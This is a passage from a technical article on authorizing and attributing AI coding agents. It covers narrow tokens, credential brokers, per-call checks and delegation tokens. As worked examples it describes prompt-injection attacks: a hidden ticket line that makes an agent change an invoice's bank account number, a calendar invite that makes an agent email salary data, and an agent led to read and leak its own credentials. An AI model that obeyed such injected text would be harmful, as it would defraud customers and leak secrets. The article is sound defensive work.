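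|---|---|---|
| Every repository, several services, one hour | Change any project, start builds and publish packages until 10:00 | The same until 09:12 |
| Code host only | Change any project until 10:00 | The same until 09:12 |
| `invoices` repository only | Change any branch of the invoice code until 10:00 | The same until 09:12 |
| One branch only | Push to the agent's branch until 10:00, perhaps after the reviewer has approved it | Put harmful code in its pull request |
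| Ten minutes, from 09:02 | Push to the agent's branch until 09:12 | Put harmful code in its pull request |
| Tied to the container's key | Nothing, without the key or signed messages | Put harmful code in its pull request |
| Transaction token inside the code host | Repeat one push for a few minutes | Put harmful code in its pull request |

A push can also have effects beyond the branch. Many companies automatically build and test every new branch, and the build job may have its own credentials. If the harmful code runs in that job, it can use those credentials, and the limits on the agent's token don't apply. An engineer who narrows the agent's token therefore also has to check what a push triggers.

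### The confused deputy

None of the steps after the branch limit reduces what a misled agent can do. Suppose someone has added a line to the ticket, in white text that the developer doesn't notice, telling the agent to replace the bank account number printed on invoices. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content that the agent reads. If the agent follows it, it still edits the right repository, pushes to the right branch before 09:12 and signs with the right key, so the code host accepts the push. If the reviewer misses the change, customers will start paying the attacker.

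Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, after a paper that Norm Hardy published in 1988. Hardy described a shared computer whose compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

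The compiler acted as a deputy for the user but also had authority of its own, and it had no way to apply the user's authority to one file and its own to another. Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which are references that carry permission to use what they refer to. A user who can't write to the billing file has no such reference to give the compiler. Macaroons and Biscuit tokens apply the same idea across a network.

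Capabilities help an agent less than they would have helped the compiler. The compiler received the file name separately from everything else, but the agent's model receives the ticket, the code and the hidden line as one text, with nothing that reliably separates the developer's instructions from the attacker's. And because the developer is allowed to edit the invoice page, a capability for that page would also permit the attacker's change.

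Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way around authorization, and argue that the harm depends on how much authority the agent has when the injection succeeds, not on how clever the text is. This is a good argument for narrow tokens. An agent misled by the hidden line could have used the one-hour token to put a backdoor into every project in the company, but the narrowed token limits it to one bad pull request, which a reviewer can reject. Narrowing doesn't prevent the agent from misusing the access it still has.

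Narrow permissions can also combine to allow something the company would never have allowed. An agent that may read private code and comment on a public project can copy the code into a comment, with each call staying within its scope. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the work they reviewed that limits the total information an agent gathers and uses to what its task requires.

### Permissions nobody knows in advance

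The ticket is for a new date format on the invoice page and doesn't mention repositories. If the fault turns out to be in the shared `dates` repository, an agent with access only to `invoices` can't fix it. After a few failures like this, an engineer will be tempted to give every agent access to everything again. Kasselman and colleagues expect somebody to translate each task into permissions before the agent requests access, but their draft doesn't cover how to do it.

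A language model could do the translation. Surapani and colleagues describe PAuth, a research system that derives permissions from the wording of a task. They point out that this approach is circular if the model helps write the rules that control it. A hidden line in the ticket could mention the `payments` repository, and the model might then add that repository to the permissions.

A company can reduce that risk by basing the token's permissions on information that the attacker can't edit. For example, it might approve a template for all bug fixes that gives the agent read access to the project's repositories and write access to one new branch. The platform would identify the project from a field that only employees can change. Templates are easy to check, but tickets that don't fit one need another solution.

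The company can start with few permissions and let the agent request more, rather than predict every permission it will need. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol lets the agent's program request a token with a larger scope when a call fails because the current token's scope is too small. The coding agent could start with `invoices`, trace the fault to `dates`, and then request a branch there. But a misled agent can request access to `payments` in the same way, so something other than the agent has to decide which requests are reasonable.

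Approval could come from a person. Kasselman and colleagues describe a protocol in which the authorization server sends a request to the user's phone, where the user approves or refuses it. They don't accept a click in the agent's own interface as authorization unless it leads to a grant from the authorization server, because otherwise the service would have to trust the agent's program to report the user's answer truthfully. They acknowledge that the protocol doesn't fit well when the need for approval arises in the middle of a task.

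Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt that reads only "Allow this action?" moves the confused deputy problem to the user, who can't see what authority they are granting. They want the prompt to show the exact operation, its inputs and the content that led the agent to request it, and to let the user approve, narrow or refuse the request. For the `dates` repository, the developer would see that the agent asked to push to one new branch after reading a particular file.

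Too many approval prompts lead people to approve without reading, while too few may let an irreversible action through. The review treats the right balance as an open question, but suggests reserving approval for actions such as payments, deletions, external messages and deployments. A person already checks the coding agent's pull request before anyone merges it. This check has an advantage over a prompt because the reviewer sees the finished change rather than a request for access, but it works only if the reviewer reads the whole change, including the line with the account number.

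### Checks on each call

A company can also put a program between the agent and its tools to check each call before it runs. Progent, a research system that Surapani and colleagues cover, does this with rules about tool names and inputs. For the coding agent, a rule could allow edits only to files under `web/invoices/` and forbid changes to the files that control builds. That would stop the agent from following a hidden instruction to alter the build script, but not from changing the account number if it is in the same file as the date.

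The program can make better decisions if it has information about where a call's inputs came from. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to email the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant tries to look up the salary and then to send the email. The checking program blocks both calls without needing to recognise the text as an attack, because the task permits only reading the calendar and because an untrusted invitation prompted the calls.

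The same check would be harder at the email service, where the program receives a valid token and an outside address but not the invitation. It has to either block all outside email or let this one through. A check close to the agent can use more information, but a sub-agent might bypass it by calling the email service by another route. The review therefore recommends checks in both places.

CaMeL, another research system, plans the steps from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted content. A special interpreter then runs those steps. An invitation can supply the time of a meeting, but it can't add a step that sends an email. This suits a calendar summary better than a bug fix, because a coding agent has to read code and test results before it knows what to do next. In the example, the plan would also come from a ticket that the attacker partly wrote.

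### What the review tested and what it judged

Surapani and colleagues ran no experiments. The test results in their review come from systems such as Progent, CaMeL and AgenTRIM, which removes tools that the agent doesn't need for its current step. Researchers evaluated these systems on AgentDojo and similar benchmarks, where an agent performs ordinary tasks while some of the content it reads contains hostile instructions. Each evaluation used a single software framework. Surapani and colleagues also criticize researchers for reporting delays and wrongly blocked calls inconsistently. This gap is serious because a check could stop every attack by blocking every call. These tests are evidence that outside checks can stop injected actions on a benchmark, but a company can't use them to estimate how much legitimate work its own agents would lose.

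The review's ratings are its authors' judgement. Two of them independently rated how well ten families of mechanisms meet seven requirements, and they initially disagreed on nine of the 70 ratings. The table gives the ratings that bear on narrowing:

| Mechanism | States exactly what it delegates | Only narrows when passed on | Limits combined use of information | Checks each call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
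| OAuth | Substantial | None | None | None |
| SPIFFE and WIMSE | None | None | None | None |
| Capabilities, including macaroons | Substantial | Complete | None | Substantial |
| Tracking where information came from | None | Partial | Partial | Substantial |
| Sandboxing | None | None | None | Complete |

"Complete" means complete for the mechanism's own purpose. A sandbox can control every file and network connection that a program uses, but it can't determine whether an email serves the user's task. Macaroons prevent anyone from removing a restriction, but they don't ensure that the right restrictions were chosen. The review found macaroons in production use, but it found only design arguments for using capabilities throughout an agent system.

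Token exchange can produce a narrower OAuth token, but the standard leaves that to the server's policy, whereas a macaroon's design guarantees it. OAuth is therefore rated "none" in the second column, though that looks harsh. According to the paper, someone using different sources could reasonably arrive at different ratings.

The paper concludes from these ratings and the documentation of existing products that the best arrangement available today combines OAuth scopes, an identity issued by the platform, and an independent check on each call, but it doesn't report testing all three together. For the coding agent, this combination would keep the hidden line from reaching other repositories or the build script, but the reviewer would still have to notice the new bank account number.

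## Keeping credentials outside the agent's container

A malicious package in the coding agent's container can copy any token there, even one that lasts ten minutes and works on only one branch. The company can avoid this by giving the container no credential that outside services accept. A credential broker, a service outside the container, holds the credentials and makes or signs calls for the agent.

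The draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires part of this separation. The language model "MUST NOT have access to an agent's credentials" or to any that its tools need, because the model could use or expose them, or a prompt injection could trick it into disclosing them.

### Where a secret can sit

The rule forbids putting a token in the model's context, which is the text the model receives. A developer might do this by pasting a token for the ticket tracker into the agent's instructions. The token then goes to the model provider with every request, and the model can repeat it in a pull request.

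More often the token is stored in the container, in a file or an environment variable (a named value that programs can read). The agent's program adds it to each request, so the token never has to be in the model's input. But a coding agent also runs commands that the model writes. One short command prints every environment variable, and the agent's program sends the output back to the model. A token in the container can therefore end up in the model's input unless something stops the model's commands from reading it.

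GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists places where a misled agent with a command line can find secrets, including configuration files, workflow logs and the kernel's records of running processes. The agent can then upload the secrets or encode them in a public comment. Code sandboxes have also exposed credentials through cloud metadata services.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design of Managed Agents, the company's service for running customers' agents. Code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could steal them just by using a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

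The company considered narrower tokens, but these rely on an assumption about what a model can't do with limited access, and models keep improving. Instead, it put the tokens where the sandbox can't reach them. It also moved the harness, the program that calls the model and passes on its tool calls, out of the sandbox. The harness doesn't receive the credentials either.

### One push through a broker

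At 09:11 the coding agent is ready to push its change to the invoice page. With a broker, the push takes four steps:

1. The git program in the container sends the push to the broker, along with proof of the container's identity, such as its SPIFFE certificate.
2. The broker checks the proof, finds the ticket assigned to that container, and confirms that the push goes to `agent/ticket-4812` in the `invoices` repository.
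3. The broker attaches a token that the code host accepts and forwards the push over its own encrypted connection.
4. The code host accepts the push, and the broker records the result and returns the response to the container.

Anthropic uses this pattern in Claude Code on the web, which runs its coding agent in a cloud sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a git client that presents a credential made for the company's proxy. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, including, for example, whether a push goes only to the configured branch. It then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

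Suppose the malicious package arrives at 09:04, as before. It can push code through the broker until the platform deletes the container at 09:12, but it has no code-host token to send elsewhere. The attacker has eight minutes of access, compared with 23 when the container held a fifteen-minute token, as long as the container's proof of identity can't be used from anywhere else. If that proof is a bearer token and the broker accepts calls from the open internet, the attacker can copy it and keep using it after 09:12. The broker should therefore accept calls only from the company's network, require proof of possession, or end the session when the platform deletes the container.

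A server's response can also leak a secret. OpenAI's *Shell* documentation demonstrates its broker with a dummy key and a call to httpbin.org, a testing site that returns the headers it receives. A real key sent to such a site would come back to the container unless the broker removed it from the response. The documentation doesn't specify whether OpenAI's broker does this.

### Placeholders for real keys

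Many command-line programs won't start unless an environment variable contains a key. OpenAI and Anthropic both solve this by giving the container a harmless placeholder string, which a proxy replaces with the real key in outgoing requests.

*From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes how OpenAI keeps credentials outside its hosted containers. All outgoing requests pass through a proxy, which adds the real secret only to requests for approved destinations. OpenAI later documented the same method for its Agents API. For example, a customer can store a GitHub token under the name `GITHUB_TOKEN` and list `api.github.com` as the only host that may receive it. If the agent prints the variable, it gets a placeholder. If it sends the placeholder to GitHub's API in a request header, the proxy replaces it with the token.

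One list of hosts controls where the container can connect, and a separate list controls where the proxy will send the credential. An agent can therefore download packages from a registry without the registry receiving the GitHub token. Anthropic's design also allows a credential without a host list, but Anthropic warns that only the sandbox's network policy then limits where the credential can go.

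A placeholder works only if the program includes the key in what it sends. The coding agent's tests fetch sample invoices from AWS, and the AWS library uses the secret key to sign each request without sending the key. With a placeholder, the library would produce an invalid signature, and the proxy would find nothing in the request to replace. For these cases, OpenAI advises customers to keep the key in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the operation. Here, the tool could download the invoices and return the files.

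When a customer replaces a leaked key, running sessions in Anthropic's Managed Agents use the new key on their next call, according to *New in Claude Managed Agents*. With OpenAI's sandboxes, the customer has to start a new session to use the new key. Deleting a key from OpenAI's store doesn't cancel it at GitHub or stop a running session, so a customer who suspects a leak also has to cancel the key at GitHub and stop the session.

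Brokers can hold refresh tokens too. Both companies store OAuth credentials this way for connections to tools, and OpenAI can renew the access token if the customer supplies a refresh token. This prevents a thief from waiting for the container to disappear and then using its last refresh token, because the container never holds one.

### A proxy, a gateway or a vault

A company can run its broker on the same machine as the agent or on a different one. It could also use a conventional secrets vault, which gives a secret to any program that proves it is authorized.

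| Arrangement | Where the secret is during a call | Can an intruder in the container copy it? | Can an intruder who controls the machine copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy beside the container | In another process on the same machine | No | Yes |
| Remote gateway | On another machine | No | No |
| Vault that hands out secrets | In the container | Yes | Yes |

The vault is the weakest of these, because the secret ends up next to the code that the model wrote. It does work with any program, though, including the AWS library. (OpenAI and Anthropic also use the word "vault" for their stores, but theirs supply the proxy and don't hand secrets to the container.)

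A proxy beside the container is easy to add and quick to reach. Docker's sandboxes use one that picks a credential based on the service the agent calls, and Docker stores the credentials in the developer's system keychain. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, has a similar proxy that never substitutes a secret unless the user has listed hosts for it. Both rely on the boundary between the agent and the rest of the machine, so an agent that escapes its container may be able to read the proxy's memory or files.

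A remote gateway still protects the credentials after a container escape, although the intruder can send it requests. The drawbacks are an extra network trip for each call and one more service whose failure stops every agent.

A broker has to read a request before it can add a credential, but most requests are encrypted between the container and the outside service. The proxy can decrypt and re-encrypt them, but then every container has to trust certificates that the proxy creates. Some programs also ignore proxy settings. Anthropic gives the example of Node.js, whose built-in function for web requests connects directly by default. If the network blocks direct connections, the request fails without leaking anything.

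A custom tool avoids decrypting the agent's traffic. The agent calls a tool such as `push_branch`, and a program outside the container makes the encrypted request. Someone has to write a tool for each service, but a tool that can only push a branch is much easier to check than arbitrary web traffic.

### GitHub's staged writes

GitHub Agentic Workflows run agents inside GitHub's system for build jobs, where by default every process on the machine can reach the same secrets. GitHub puts the agent in its own container and runs three other, trusted containers. One is a firewall that limits where the agent can connect. Another is an API proxy that holds the key for the model provider, and the third is a Model Context Protocol (MCP) gateway that holds the keys for the agent's tools.

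A coding agent needs the compilers and other programs installed on the machine, and reinstalling them in its container would be slow. GitHub therefore gives the agent a read-only view of the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones to hide secrets. This protects only the secrets in folders that somebody remembered to cover.

The agent also can't write to GitHub while it runs. It can read issues and code through one tool, and it submits proposed changes through another, which only stores them. After the agent exits, a separate stage checks the stored changes and sends only those that pass to GitHub. This stage rejects kinds of change that the workflow's author didn't allow, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links.

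The four designs give the container different things and check different parts of a call:

| Design | What the container holds | What the broker checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the web, for git | A credential for the proxy only | The branch and the contents of the git request |
| OpenAI's hosted sandboxes | A placeholder | The destination host |
| Managed Agents, for command-line tools | A placeholder | The destination host, if the customer lists any |
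| GitHub Agentic Workflows | No secrets | The kind, number and content of changes, after the agent exits |

Managed Agents treats git differently from other tools. Anthropic uses a repository's access token to clone it into the sandbox, then connects the token to git's settings there so that the agent can push without handling the token. In an ordinary git installation, this would leave the token in a file that any command could read. Anthropic says the sandbox can't reach its tokens but doesn't explain how it prevents this.

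These are the companies' own accounts of their products. None of them reports an outside test of whether an agent could get the credentials out.

### The aiAuthZ experiment

*AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) measured how well a remote gateway blocks harmful tool calls. The paper is a preprint by a single author at SportsVision AI, which released the gateway.

In aiAuthZ, each user has a secret key and signs every message to the agent. The signature is an HMAC that covers the user's name, session, message content, time and a single-use random value. To use a tool, the agent must send the gateway the ID of the latest signed message. The gateway looks up who signed it and checks that person's role, the tool's inputs and a limit on the number of calls. If a stranger in a shared chat writes "the owner approved this", the gateway still applies the stranger's permissions. Once the gateway allows a call,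 its credential broker replaces named placeholders with real secrets.

Kodathala adapted eight attacks from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to subvert live agents that had access to email, files and a command line. Kodathala ran each attack five times on each of 15 models, with dangerous tools available and at different levels of randomness. A combination of attack and model counted as an attempt if the model called the dangerous tool in any of the five runs.

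Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three each. Qwen3 Max refused one of the four attacks it received before its provider cut off further requests. Together, the models attempted 44 of 116 combinations, and the gateway blocked every attempt. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, excluding the network trip to a gateway on another machine.

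The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because Kodathala told the gateway that the caller wasn't the owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. Kodathala concedes this and argues that the useful result is the gateway's consistency, since the models' results varied widely.

The same study includes a more direct test of the signatures, using nine cases. The full design blocked all nine. A version that checked only the tools' inputs blocked four and missed the other five because a stranger was asking for something the owner was allowed to do. Kodathala wrote the weaker version, modelling it on another product's rules, so the comparison shows what signatures add to aiAuthZ but isn't a fair ranking of products.

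The signatures don't protect against the line hidden in the invoice ticket, because the agent reads it while working for a developer who is allowed to edit that page. Kodathala tested this kind of attack on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, using 20 pairs of task and attack for each of two models. No attack succeeded, even without the gateway. The gateway used a list of known payees to block seven calls that would have helped the attacker. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models.

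None of these tests measured the credential broker. The best argument for it in the paper is that it limits the damage when a model bypasses the gateway. This happened when Kodathala connected two agent programs to the gateway but left their built-in tools on. The model used the built-in tools and never contacted the gateway. With a broker, those tools have no secrets to use, though they can still delete local files.

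### Harmful requests through the broker

An agent that can't read a credential can still use it. If the agent follows a hidden instruction to change a bank account number, the credential broker still attaches the token, because the push comes from the right container and goes to the right branch.

If a clever model can do unexpected damage with a limited token, it can do the same damage by sending requests to a broker that holds one, which weakens Anthropic's case against relying on narrow tokens. But the broker does prevent the agent, or a thief, from using that token elsewhere.

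How much misuse a broker prevents depends on what it checks. Suppose a company stores a GitHub token that can delete repositories and adds `api.github.com` to OpenAI's list of allowed hosts. Entries in that list can't include a path, so the proxy will add the token even to a request that deletes a repository. The company still needs to limit the token's permissions or use a broker that checks what each request would do, as Anthropic's git proxy does.

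Checking the destination host also can't stop an agent from sending data to someone else who uses the same service. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any domain on its list of allowed domains. If the list includes a public code host, an attacker can open an account there and wait for the agent to post the company's code to it.

GitHub holds back the agent's writes and inspects them. That would catch an agent that opened fifty pull requests, and it might catch a stolen key in a comment. It would miss the new account number, because a filter would have nothing to recognise in a single pull request that changes eight digits. Staging also suits only agents that can finish without seeing the effect of their changes. An agent that has to create a database and then fill it needs the database to be created before the agent exits.

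### The broker as a target

A broker that serves forty containers is a much better target than a single container with one narrow token, especially if the broker stores long-lived keys for services that offer no other kind. Kodathala acknowledges that an intruder who controls the gateway's host defeats the whole design. In GitHub's system, GitHub has to trust the firewall, the API proxy and the MCP gateway, and the MCP gateway can start other containers.

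Attackers already target software that can serve as a credential broker. LiteLLM is one of the programs that Anthropic suggests for adding credentials to model calls. Kodathala cites a report that backdoored versions of LiteLLM were downloaded about 47,000 times in the three hours before they disappeared from the Python package registry. A company that installed one as its broker would have been running the attacker's code in the program that handles its keys.

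Defenders of brokers can reply that a broker is much easier to protect than an agent's container. It runs the same small program every day, doesn't install packages for each ticket, and doesn't run commands from a model. A company can also use separate brokers, so that the one for coding agents holds no keys for the payment system. Project Navi (2026), a small company that responded to NIST's concept paper, proposes a design based on its own platform, with separate containers for the untrusted agent, the broker and a "privileged runner".

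On balance, a broker seems worthwhile for agents that run unfamiliar code, since the credentials would otherwise sit where that code runs. Its benefit is less clear for an agent that only calls three fixed internal services that already accept its SPIFFE certificate, because the broker would give attackers another target and remove very little risk.

### Whose name the outside service sees

When the broker pushes the change, the code host checks the broker's token. If the broker uses one token for all forty coding agents, the code host records forty pushes from the same account, just as it would with a shared API key.

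Giving each repository its own token, as Managed Agents does for git, links a request to a project but not to a particular run. The broker could instead request a separate token for each task, if the code host issues them. It could also pass on a message signed by the agent, but many outside services accept only their own tokens and would ignore it.

The broker can identify which container sent each request, so its log can supply the missing name if somebody keeps the log and can match it to the code host's. That makes the broker the main source of evidence about what the agent did. In aiAuthZ, the gateway holds a copy of every user's signing key, so it could forge a user's approval. Kodathala concedes that aiAuthZ's records can serve as evidence for the company that runs it but can't prove anything to an outsider who doesn't trust that company.

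## Attribution: which agent acted, and for whom

Suppose the reviewer misses the new bank account number and merges the pull request. Three weeks later a customer calls to ask why the company has changed banks, and the company investigates. The code host's log shows that `coding-agent` pushed the change at 09:11 on 7 October.

Attribution means tracing an action to the agent instance, the task and the person behind it. Forty copies of the agent were running that morning, so the log entry is only a start. The investigators want to know which copy pushed the change, which model and instructions it was using, which ticket it was working on, and on whose authority. A container identity answers at most one of these questions:

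| Question | SPIFFE ID | Kubernetes token | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which running instance? | No, because the copies share it | Yes, if someone recorded the pod's UID | The credential broker's log |
| Which model and instructions? | No | No | The agent's settings and the model provider's records |
| Which task? | No | No | The platform's list of assigned tickets |
| On whose authority? | No | No | The ticket tracker |

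If the code host recorded the pod's UID and the platform recorded which ticket it gave that pod, the investigators can trace the push to ticket 4812 and then to the developer who assigned it.

But the developer did nothing wrong. She authorised the agent to work on the ticket, and somebody else added the hidden line. To find that person, the investigators need the ticket's edit history, which isn't part of any identity system. An agent can act on one person's authority while carrying out another person's wishes, which seldom happens with a payment service.

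In *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) similarly distinguish the identity of a model (its trained weights), an agent (its system prompt, settings and tools), a workload (the running process) and a delegation (what a person has authorised). They warn that people who confuse these choose the wrong tools. They also claim that workload identity can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies without anyone enrolling each one, which is true of pod UIDs but not of shared SPIFFE IDs.

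### Is an agent just a workload?

The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues bases most of its design on the idea that "Agents are workloads", the heading of one of its sections. An agent is a running program that calls other systems, so it needs a name, a credential and permissions like any other workload. Each agent must have exactly one identifier, which stays the same when its credentials are replaced.

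The case for this view is largely practical. Engineers already run workload identity systems at scale, and companies that invent separate systems for agents will repeat old work and end up with incompatible products. According to a conference talk cited by Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block already uses SPIFFE, the WIMSE group's designs and OAuth together in production.

Critics reply that this identifies the program's runtime but not the authority behind its actions or how it will behave. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which publishes online login standards, South (2025) argues that a workload's identity confirms what it is, but that an agent's behaviour also matters. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue in *Five Primitives for Governing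 Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that knowing which workload is calling is necessary but not sufficient when the caller chooses its own actions.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The IETF draft covers workload identity, but it also uses OAuth to record the person an agent acts for. Oswal and Cadeddu build their own product on SPIFFE. Three of the draft's six authors, Jeff Lombardo, Nick Steele and Aaron Parecki, also contributed to South's paper. One of Otsuka's criticisms is also out of date. The version of the draft they reviewed had only a placeholder for its security section, which the July version fills in, mostly by referring to the standards it builds on.

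Several participants have commercial ties related to their positions. Kasselman's employer sells workload identity software, Oswal and Cadeddu's company sells a system that checks agents' actions, and WorkOS, which sells login software, paid for some of South's time. Oswal and Cadeddu say their paper is not an evaluation, and their system runs only in a few private pilots.

The dispute stems from a disagreement about what counts as part of the agent. The draft treats the model as an outside service that the agent calls, while the critics count the model and its instructions as parts of the agent. The difference matters when somebody changes the model.

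### A new model under the same name

Suppose the platform team changes a setting so that the coding agent calls a newer model. The setting isn't stored in the container image, so the image digest stays the same, as do the service account and the SPIFFE ID. The issuer's checks all pass, and the code host still accepts pushes from `coding-agent`.

An agent's model determines what it does, and a newer model might be easier to mislead with white text in a ticket. To find out whether that happened, an investigator has to separate Monday's pushes, made with the new model, from the previous week's. The investigator can't use the agent's name to do this, because it stayed the same when the model changed. Keeping the name is fine if the model is an outside service, just as a payment service keeps its name when somebody upgrades its database.

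Oswal and Cadeddu extend the point to all of an agent's components. Somebody could replace a software package, the prompt template or a tool's description. The model reads that description before deciding what to call, so changing it alters the agent's behaviour without changing its code. The agent would still authenticate correctly and request only permitted actions, and the log would be "an accurate account of a compromised thing behaving legitimately". Their own product has the same gap, because they haven't connected their software for analysing an agent's components to the system that approves each action.

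The IETF draft proposes a reassessment at each renewal, which would partly address this problem because an issuer could refuse to renew when the model setting doesn't match an approved list. But if another company runs the model, the issuer has to rely on the agent's settings or what the provider reports. The provider could redirect requests to a different model under the same product name without changing the settings or the container image.

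Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to tie an agent's identity to its model by putting a hash of the model's parameters and software version in the agent's identity document. Any change to either would invalidate the identity. This could suit a company that runs its own model, though it would need to issue new identities after every update. A customer of a hosted model can't compute the hash because it doesn't have the parameters.

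South describes a less drastic option, in which the agent keeps its name and its credential gains fields for the model, provider and version. This seems better for the coding agent, because access rules can keep referring to `coding-agent` while investigators can sort its pushes by model. The fields are only as reliable as whoever fills them in, but a setting that the platform copies into each credential is much better evidence than an engineer's memory three weeks later.

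Knowing which model was used doesn't fully explain the push, however. The same model can produce different output from the same input, so the investigators can't rerun the ticket and expect the same edit. They also can't easily tell whether the model made a bad choice, a tool description misled it, or somebody had compromised a package. Oswal and Cadeddu call that problem unsolved.

### One agent that starts three others

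Suppose the coding agent divides the invoice ticket among three sub-agents. One finds out how other pages format dates, another edits the invoice page, and a third writes tests. Whether the company can later tell which sub-agent took which action depends on how its platform runs them.

If the sub-agents are extra loops inside the coding agent's program, all four agents run in one process with one credential. Each fits the draft's definition of an agent, but only one workload is running, which is a problem for the claim that agents are workloads. The reverse happens in Anthropic's Managed Agents, where one agent spans two workloads because its harness runs outside the sandbox.

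If each sub-agent gets its own container under the same service account, there are four pod UIDs but still one name. The platform could instead give each kind of sub-agent a separate name, such as `date-finder`. That makes the log clearer, but the credential still doesn't record that the coding agent started `date-finder` or which ticket it was for.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues puts the agent in a token's `client_id` field and the person in `sub`. That leaves two fields for three parties: the developer, the coding agent and `date-finder`. If the token names the developer and `date-finder`, the record omits the coding agent, even though it decided to delegate. The draft recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task, including the authority each agent received. It doesn't define a field for the chain, but the token exchange standard it relies on has one.

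The critics don't have a finished solution either. South wants the last service in a chain to be able to verify the path back to the original user, but lists this as an unsolved problem. According to Otsuka and colleagues, by the third or fourth step no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised which agent to take which action.

### A token that records the chain

The token exchange standard, RFC 8693, defines an actor field, `act`, for the party that is acting on someone else's behalf. Suppose the developer's account is called `dana`. When `date-finder` reads the shared `dates` repository, its token could contain:

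```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "company-code-host",
  "scope": "dates:read",
  "exp": 1791364320,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/date-finder",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://company.example/coding-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `sub` is now the person whose authority the agents are using. The outer `act` names the agent making the call, and the `act` inside it names the agent that delegated the work. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest agent in the innermost `act`.

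The company's authorization server builds the record one exchange at a time:

1. Dana assigns the ticket, and the server issues a token with `dana` as the subject and `coding-agent` as the actor.
2. The coding agent starts `date-finder`, which has its own credential from the platform.
3. The server receives an exchange request with both the first token and `date-finder`'s credential. It checks them and its own policy.
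4. The server issues the token above, which permits only reading `dates`.

The coding agent or a credential broker should send the request in the third step, so that `date-finder` never holds the broader token.

When the code host decides whether to allow the call, the standard lets it consider only the subject and the current actor. The token's inner layers record the earlier actors for investigators. A company that wants to block every request that has passed through a particular agent would have to enforce that rule at its own authorization server, before the server issues the token.

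South expects such tokens to let a log record which specific agent instance acted, but that works only if each instance has its own name in the actor field. If all forty copies of the coding agent are called `coding-agent`, the token identifies Dana and the kind of agent but not the copy. The company could put a run number in the name, or add separate fields for the pod's UID and the ticket number, though other companies' services may ignore fields they don't recognise.

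The agent's name can also appear in different fields. South suggests `act` or `azp`, an older field for the party that received a token, while Kasselman and colleagues use `client_id`. A service that checks only `act` would miss an agent that another authorization server recorded in `client_id`.

The record can also have gaps, because the chain contains only the agents reported to the authorization server. If the coding agent gives its own token to `date-finder`, there is no exchange, and the code host records the coding agent as the caller. Only the server signs the token, so anyone who reads it has to trust that the server recorded the chain correctly. Otsuka and colleagues suggest research into schemes in which each agent signs a statement of who gave it the work and whom it passed the work to, so that a chain wouldn't depend on one signer.

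### When the log shows only the person

Many agents use something simpler than a delegation token. Dana could give the coding agent her own access token for the code host, and it would then push changes as Dana. This is impersonation, and South reports that agents often work this way today. The arrangement determines what the code host is able to log:

| What the agent presents | Whom the code host can record |
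|---|---|
| Dana's own password or token | Dana |
| An API key that forty agents share | The shared account |
| The agent's own credential | `coding-agent` |
| A delegation token with one actor | Dana and `coding-agent` |
| A delegation token with nested actors | Dana, `date-finder` and `coding-agent` |

Under impersonation, the log entry for the changed account number would look as though Dana had typed it herself, and she would have trouble proving that she hadn't. An employee who did redirect the payments could also blame the agent, since the log wouldn't show which of them had made the change.

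Oswal and Cadeddu point out that the loss spreads to every later system. If the push triggers a build and the build triggers a deployment, each log repeats Dana's name. Nobody can correct these entries afterwards, because no system recorded whether Dana or her agent acted.

Some agents can't easily avoid impersonation. An agent that operates a web browser clicks the same buttons as its user, inside the user's logged-in session, so there may be no separate access token to carry an actor field. South describes a proposed standard, Web Bot Auth, in which an agent's operator signs each web request so that the website can recognise which company's browsing agent sent it. The signature doesn't show what the user told the agent to do, but it would at least distinguish the agent's clicks from Dana's.

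### Authority and intention

Even with a perfect delegation token, the investigators would still go to Dana. The token would show that the coding agent pushed the change with her authority, but not that she had asked only for a new date format.

A system could also record what the person asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol does this for purchases. As South describes it, the user signs an "Intent Mandate" that contains the instruction, and later a "Cart Mandate" that approves a specific purchase. If the user approved some kinds of purchase in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate.

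A signed ticket would help the company only if the attacker added the hidden line after Dana signed. The signature would then no longer match, and the platform could refuse to start the agent. If the line was already there when she signed, her signature would cover the attacker's instruction too. A second signature on the finished change would be stronger evidence, but Dana would have to notice eight altered digits, which the reviewer failed to do.

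Sometimes several people direct one agent. South gives the example of agents in shared codebases and group chats, where users with different permissions work towards a common goal, and finds no widely used protocol for this. Suppose four engineers discuss the invoice page in a chat channel and the coding agent acts on the whole conversation. The `sub` field can name only one engineer. If the platform picks whoever wrote last, that person gets the credit or blame for a joint request. The choice also affects what the agent is allowed to do, because the engineers may have different access.

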